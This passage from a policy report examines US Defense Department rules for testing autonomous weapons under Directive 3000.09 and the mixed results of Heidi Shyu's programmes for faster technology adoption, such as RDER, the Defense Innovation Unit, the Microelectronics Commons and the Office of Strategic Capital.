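Shyu's post therefore gave her a say in whether a new autonomous weapon entered development, but not in whether troops received it. At the first stage there are few test results, so the reviewers look at the design and the plans for testing. By the second stage there should be test evidence, but her office no longer took part in the formal decision. The arrangement follows the 2018 split of the old acquisition office. It also conflicts with the continuum she favored, since the official who approved the test plan does not rule on the results.

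Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review.

The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including against an adversary that adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Any change to the system after operational testing requires regression testing, which checks that safety features still work. The linear approach in the table would therefore not be good enough for an autonomous weapon, and on this point the rules matched what Shyu had told senators in 2021.

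The directive sets no passing score, such as a limit on how many trucks a weapon may mistake for tanks. A single number would make little sense for both a torpedo and a drone over a city. Officials have to decide the acceptable error for each weapon, so the strictness of the policy depends heavily on who reviews the evidence and how much of it they demand.

### Measuring trust

At the 2023 conference, Kimberly Sablon, Shyu's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, announced a pilot Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, led by the Software Engineering Institute. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its performance warrants. Operators accept false alerts when they trust a machine too much and ignore good ones when they trust it too little. In the drone example, a calibrated operator would accept about three in five alerts from the old version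 and two in five from the new one, and would check trucks with tarpaulins most carefully.

The center was to develop standard methods for producing evidence of assurance and for calibrating trust in human-machine teams. It was also to bring testers together with researchers and purchasing officials, and to involve military users in design and training, DefenseScoop reported. Sablon told another conference that people and autonomous machines interact at different levels, and that the department was "taking some critical steps" to address this, according to GovCIO Media & Research (2023). These announcements described the center's purpose before it had results to report.

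The idea improves on a simple pass-or-fail test because it includes the operator in the test. But it is harder to measure than accuracy, because researchers have to observe how people behave when the machine is right and when it is wrong. Tired soldiers under fire may also behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory.

Sablon also wanted continuous adversarial testing, in which a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. In August 2024 she said that military AI had to resist deception and work in places as different as a jungle and a city, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *The Importance of AI* (2024). She promoted AI Passport, a software framework through which the department, companies and allies could share data sets, models and evaluations. Sharing can spare one service from repeating another's work, but an evaluation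 done in a jungle may be a poor guide to how a system will perform in a city.

The fullest guidance appeared after Shyu left. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems came out the following month, so her staff probably did much of the work on it. Later in 2025, the Department of Defense published its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, on developmental testing. It describes the "novel challenges" of removing human operators, or greatly reducing their role, and calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. The department published this guidance four years after Shyu told senators that its testing methods did not suit these systems.

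### Criticism and the pace of change

Outside observers noticed the delay while she was in office. DefenseScoop wrote in September 2023 that parts of the department had been using AI for years but that some guidance was still missing. That June, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported that the Pentagon lacked department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and the department agreed with its recommendation to write some. The report was more about purchasing than testing, but the two are hard to separate because, without common guidance, each program office has to decide for itself what evidence to demand from a seller. An office with little experience of AI may not know to ask for the truck images.

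Continuous testing also requires staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and said that an internal review had found redundant work there. Operational testing continued because the armed services run most of the tests themselves, but the order left fewer independent experts to check the results just as the department's guidebooks were calling for more frequent evaluation.

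Senators have since questioned whether Directive 3000.09 suits the current pace of AI. Its definition of an autonomous weapon probably still works, because it depends on what the weapon does rather than the technology inside it. The rule on testing after changes is manageable for a weapon whose software changes once a year, but a model that engineers retrain every week would need either largely automated tests or a limit on how often new versions reach the field.

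The directive is also a department policy and not a law, so the Pentagon's leaders can loosen it without a vote in Congress. A statute would bind them more firmly but would be slower to amend when the technology changed.

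## The programmes meant to speed adoption, and their results

Four programmes funded work toward Shyu's aim of faster adoption. The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve was her own project, while the Defense Innovation Unit predated her term. The Microelectronics Commons and the Office of Strategic Capital both started while she was in office and needed years to produce anything.

### The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve

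The Army, Navy and Air Force buy most American weapons, but the combatant commands, such as the one responsible for the Middle East, use them in war. In 2021 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that the services were overlooking the commands' needs. The Pentagon created the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, or RDER, in response, according to Defense News' *Pentagon chief technologist argues case for rapid experimentation fund* (2024). Shyu's office ran it so that no single service's priorities would dominate.

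Her staff looked for a problem that several commands and services shared, then for an existing prototype that might solve it. According to HigherGov's *Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER)*, they tested the prototype in simulations and in large military exercises, some with a team playing the enemy. A panel of senior officials then decided whether it should go into production. The cycle would take about two years.

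In April 2022 Shyu told a Senate Armed Services Committee panel that experiments would run in two "sprints" a year, starting in fiscal 2023. A prototype that fell short could return in a later sprint after a redesign. Her office had already chosen 32 technologies. She said the office could demonstrate them in 2023 and 2024 and "push it out by 2025."

Shyu asked Congress for $358 million for fiscal 2023 but received $272 million, so her office cut the list to 23 projects. Lawmakers also passed the budget late, and the money did not arrive until March 2023. By then, the program had gone about two years without funding. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Shyu's office requested $687 million for 2024 and $450 million for 2025. In March 2024 she complained that stopgap budgets used up half of every year, according to Breaking Defense's *Shyu* (2024).

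That August she told reporters that Congress had provided "less than half" of the funding she requested. Congress provided about three-quarters of the request in the first year, so her statement overstates that year's cut, though she may have been referring to a later year.

The first round had narrowed considerably by then:

| Stage, as of August 2024 | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Proposed | More than 200 |
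| Selected | 32 |
| Funded for field tests | 23 |
| Transitioned to a service | 9 |
| Transitioned, with money in the services' 2025 budget requests | 5 |

The Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee wanted to move some of RDER's money elsewhere. Its members wrote that the program had "not resulted in accelerated fielding outcomes" and lacked support from the services. They proposed a new fund that could pay for efforts such as Replicator, the Pentagon's plan to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025. The fund would probably have done more for autonomy than RDER did.

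Shyu blamed the delays on Congress and said that the commands were RDER's main customers. Her spokesman added that the first round would not end until 2025 and that senior leaders had yet to consider 11 more of its projects. The point about timing was fair, since the senators were judging a two-year process before it was over. But the commands still relied on the services to buy the equipment, which weakened Shyu's argument about customers.

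In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon R&D chief defends RDER experimentation initiative after Senate broadside*, Shyu said that every service and command had agreed that the first four sets of prototypes were ready for production. But a service can agree that a prototype works without committing money to it. Navy officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that Shyu's office had chosen some projects that did not match the Navy's priorities. Army officials said they had at first thought RDER funding was "free money." In fiscal 2024 they learned that the department would cut their other research funds to offset it.

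GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) also explains why the office could do little about this. Officials in the office said they saw only summary figures for the services' research budgets and generally had less than two weeks to review them. GAO recommended that Congress consider giving the office power to certify those budgets.

#### What RDER produced

By August 2024, officials had named seven of the nine transitioned projects. The other two were too secret to discuss. Three improved existing equipment: an unmanned speedboat, the Reaper drone and older fighter jets. The other four named projects were surveillance balloons, an underwater communications system and two kinds of targeting post that combine information from many sensors. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon reveals 5 more funded RDER projects, including a top Marine priority* (2024) describes all seven, and none of the descriptions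 mentions AI. Only the speedboat was clearly an autonomy project, since the Reaper upgrade concerned communications and sensors.

One of the targeting posts, the Maritime Targeting Cell, is good evidence for Shyu's claim that "we're doing things because the services are not." In 2023 the Navy had put the $45.3 million cell at the top of a list of needs that its budget did not cover. RDER improved the cell's communications and helped the Marines get it sooner.

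The speedboat was in service with a Navy squadron in California by August 2024, so at least one project met Shyu's 2025 date. RDER had helped it win money from another program in her office, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT). APFIT, which is roughly the fund Shyu had asked senators for in 2022, pays smaller companies to begin production while they wait for the regular budget. Officials said the money brought production forward by at least two years, and they credited RDER with saving the Marines five years on the other targeting post. Both figures rest on the department's estimates of how long the work would have taken otherwise.

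By February 2026 the count looked much better, with GAO reporting, using the department's data, that 19 of the 23 projects (83 percent) had transitioned. The department says it counts a transition when a prototype moves into a service's program of record. But it defines "no transition" as a prototype that failed technically or did not "inform" a service's program, and a prototype can inform a program without anyone buying it.

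The Vanilla, a drone that can stay airborne for very long periods, graduated from RDER in 2024. A year later, three commands were still assessing it, and it had not yet become part of a program of record. Its manufacturer was using APFIT money to prepare for that step and planned to raise production from one aircraft a month to four, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon officials tout rapid experimentation at courtyard showcase* (2025).

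Two other prototyping programs in the same office had transition rates of 87 and 83 percent for 2023. The services typically pay at least half the cost of projects in the first, Defense Innovation Acceleration, which gives them a reason to choose projects they expect to use. RDER matched these rates without that cost-sharing. That could mean its projects were just as good, or that the measure is too loose to show a difference.

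GAO lists only $24.8 million for RDER in 2023, though Congress provided $272 million. GAO's figure appears to cover only the Pentagon's central account. The military services had their own accounts, and the Air Force alone requested $154.3 million for RDER in 2024, according to HigherGov.

In June 2025, five months after Shyu left, the department proposed canceling RDER. It would fund existing projects until they finished but start no new ones. Budget officials wrote that they wanted to "streamline defense innovation redundancy," as Maher reported in *Pentagon terminates RDER program, military services assuming responsibility in FY-25* (2025). Alexander Lovett, who oversaw prototyping, told reporters that the method had been "institutionalized" and no longer needed a separate program.

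Lovett had some evidence for this. The department kept RDER's twice-yearly technology trials, known as T-REX, and planned to focus them on drones and counter-drone systems for the next few years. Autonomy is therefore more prominent in the trials than it was among RDER's first graduates. But without RDER, a useful prototype that no service wants to fund no longer has a dedicated source of money, which was Hyten's original concern.

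### The Defense Innovation Unit

The Defense Innovation Unit looks for products that companies have already developed for civilian customers. A military organization brings it a problem, and the unit invites companies to propose solutions rather than writing a detailed specification first. It signs the winner to an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from most of the usual procurement rules. If the prototype works, the customer can order more from the same company without a second competition.

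Michael Brown, then the unit's director, said at the April 2022 hearing that his staff tried to sign companies within 90 days and to deliver software within a year and hardware within two. He said the unit had started 37 projects the previous year, double its historical average, and had brought 100 new suppliers to the department.

The unit had also completed 43 transitions since 2015, a rate of 45 percent. Brown counted a transition only if the prototype worked, a production contract was in place and the buyer had money in its budget. By that standard, at most five of RDER's first nine successes would have qualified in August 2024. One of the unit's 43 transitions was a type of radar satellite that can take images at night and through clouds. Brown said it had given the world images of Russian forces around Ukraine and helped the United States predict the invasion.

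GAO later found that the unit had made 450 prototype awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023 and that 51 percent of completed prototypes had led to production. That is higher than the 45 percent Brown gave in his testimony, but the two figures may not be comparable because he did not say whether his included unfinished projects.

Critics mainly say the unit is too small to change what the military buys, and Brown's own figure of less than 1 percent of procurement supports them. He blamed the department's slowness in setting requirements and budgets. He wanted Congress to fund a continuing need, such as small drones, without tying the money to a particular product, so that buyers could switch when a better one appeared. This would suit fast-changing AI models. But Congress would know less about what it was paying for, and GAO has noted that lawmakers rely on the existing process for oversight.

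Brown mentioned AI, energy and cybersecurity as fields in the unit's portfolio, but he did not say how many of the 43 transitions involved AI.

Shyu had classed AI and autonomy as technologies to adopt from industry, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was the agency best equipped to do that. In April 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ended her direct oversight of the unit by having its director report directly to him. Department leaders were concerned that the military was adopting commercial technology too slowly and on too small a scale. Under a set of changes called DIU 3.0, the unit turned toward the military's most urgent operational needs.

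Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the move in 2026, putting the unit back under the chief technology officer, by then Emil Michael, along with the department's AI office. Michael told a House panel that having the offices together reduced duplication and gave companies a clear path from prototype to large-scale production, according to Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. Hegseth moved the unit back for much the same reason Austin had moved it out, to speed up adoption. It is too early to judge the results, since the unit's new director, Owen West, had been in the job for only seven weeks when he testified.

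West said that Hegseth had ordered a "pivot to unmanned systems." The unit was helping to run a program called Drone Dominance, in which the department commits to purchases in advance. Unlike a prototype contract alone, this commitment gives a manufacturer a reason to build a production line before the first delivery.

### The Microelectronics Commons

The Microelectronics Commons supports the chips that AI runs on. When an enemy jams a drone's communications, the drone's AI has to run on an onboard chip that uses little power and does not overheat. Training a large model requires much more powerful chips, and the most advanced chip factories are mostly overseas. At the April 2022 hearing, Senator Mark Kelly said that the American share of chip production had fallen from about 40 percent to 12 percent.

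Shyu described the Commons as a network of regional "lab-to-fab" facilities ("fab" is short for fabrication plant). A university team with a new chip material can usually make a few samples in its own lab, but commercial manufacturers have little reason to interrupt profitable production to try an unproven process. A regional hub lets the team make and test its chips in conditions closer to a factory's. If the process works, a production plant can adopt it.

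She told the senators that the Commons would receive $400 million a year for five years, and thanked Congress for the $52 billion chip package that would pay for it. Kelly reminded her that the package was not yet law. Congress passed it that summer as the CHIPS and Science Act.

In September 2023 the department chose eight hubs and awarded them $238 million. Stanford University led the AI hardware hub, and the others were based in Massachusetts, New York, Ohio, Indiana, North Carolina, Arizona and southern California. A year later the department awarded another $269 million for 33 projects at the hubs. The Commons covered six technical fields, including AI hardware, quantum technology, wireless networks and electronic warfare, so only part of the money went to AI.

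A hub can show that a new chip works, but it cannot supply the military in large numbers. Shyu's partial answer was that her office was also paying for work on an American commercial foundry that could make the most advanced chips, which she put at below three nanometers. The department would use the foundry's ordinary commercial process and add a further layer for classified chips if needed. This project probably matters more than the hubs for the powerful processors that train large AI models.

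The department's ten-year plan for the Commons includes faster prototyping of AI hardware among its goals. The hubs were less than three years old when Michael promised continued support for microelectronics, in testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Science and Technology Priorities in Review of the Defense Authorization Request* (2026). A lack of finished military equipment would therefore not yet count as failure. The five years of funding will run out well before the plan ends.

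### The Office of Strategic Capital

In 2021 Shyu told senators that the Pentagon could play a "liaison role" between venture capital firms and small companies. A liaison introduces investors to companies and explains what the military might buy, without risking public money. The Office of Strategic Capital, which Austin created in December 2022 with Jason Rathje as its first director, went well beyond that role because it could lend money.

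Suppose a company needs $100 million for a factory that makes drone motors. Private investors can't be sure the military will place an order, so they will put in $50 million only if someone else provides the rest. The office lends the other $50 million, to be repaid over many years, and the investors go ahead. With a loan guarantee, a bank would lend the $50 million instead, and the government would promise to cover some or all of the loss if the company failed.

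Lending also stretches a small budget, because Congress only has to set aside roughly what the government expects a loan to cost it over time. If officials expect to lose 10 cents on each dollar, a $50 million loan uses only $5 million of the budget. AIP reported that the Biden administration requested $99 million for the office for fiscal 2024.

The office announced its first direct loan in August 2025, seven months after Shyu left. It lent $150 million to MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, to expand its processing of the metals. The loan is only distantly connected to autonomy, through the rare-earth magnets in drones' electric motors. In 2026 Michael cited deals for critical minerals as an example of what the office could do quickly.

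AI companies need this kind of help much less. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, told the House panel that the leading AI laboratories had raised more than $120 billion in 2025. A loan the size of MP Materials' would make little difference to them. Public lending makes more sense for mines, chip plants and component factories, which cost a lot to build and may take years to earn anything back.

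Even there, the benefit is hard to measure. Taxpayers bear the loss if a borrower fails. A loan repaid in full costs the government much less than a grant, but the company may have been sound enough to borrow from a bank.
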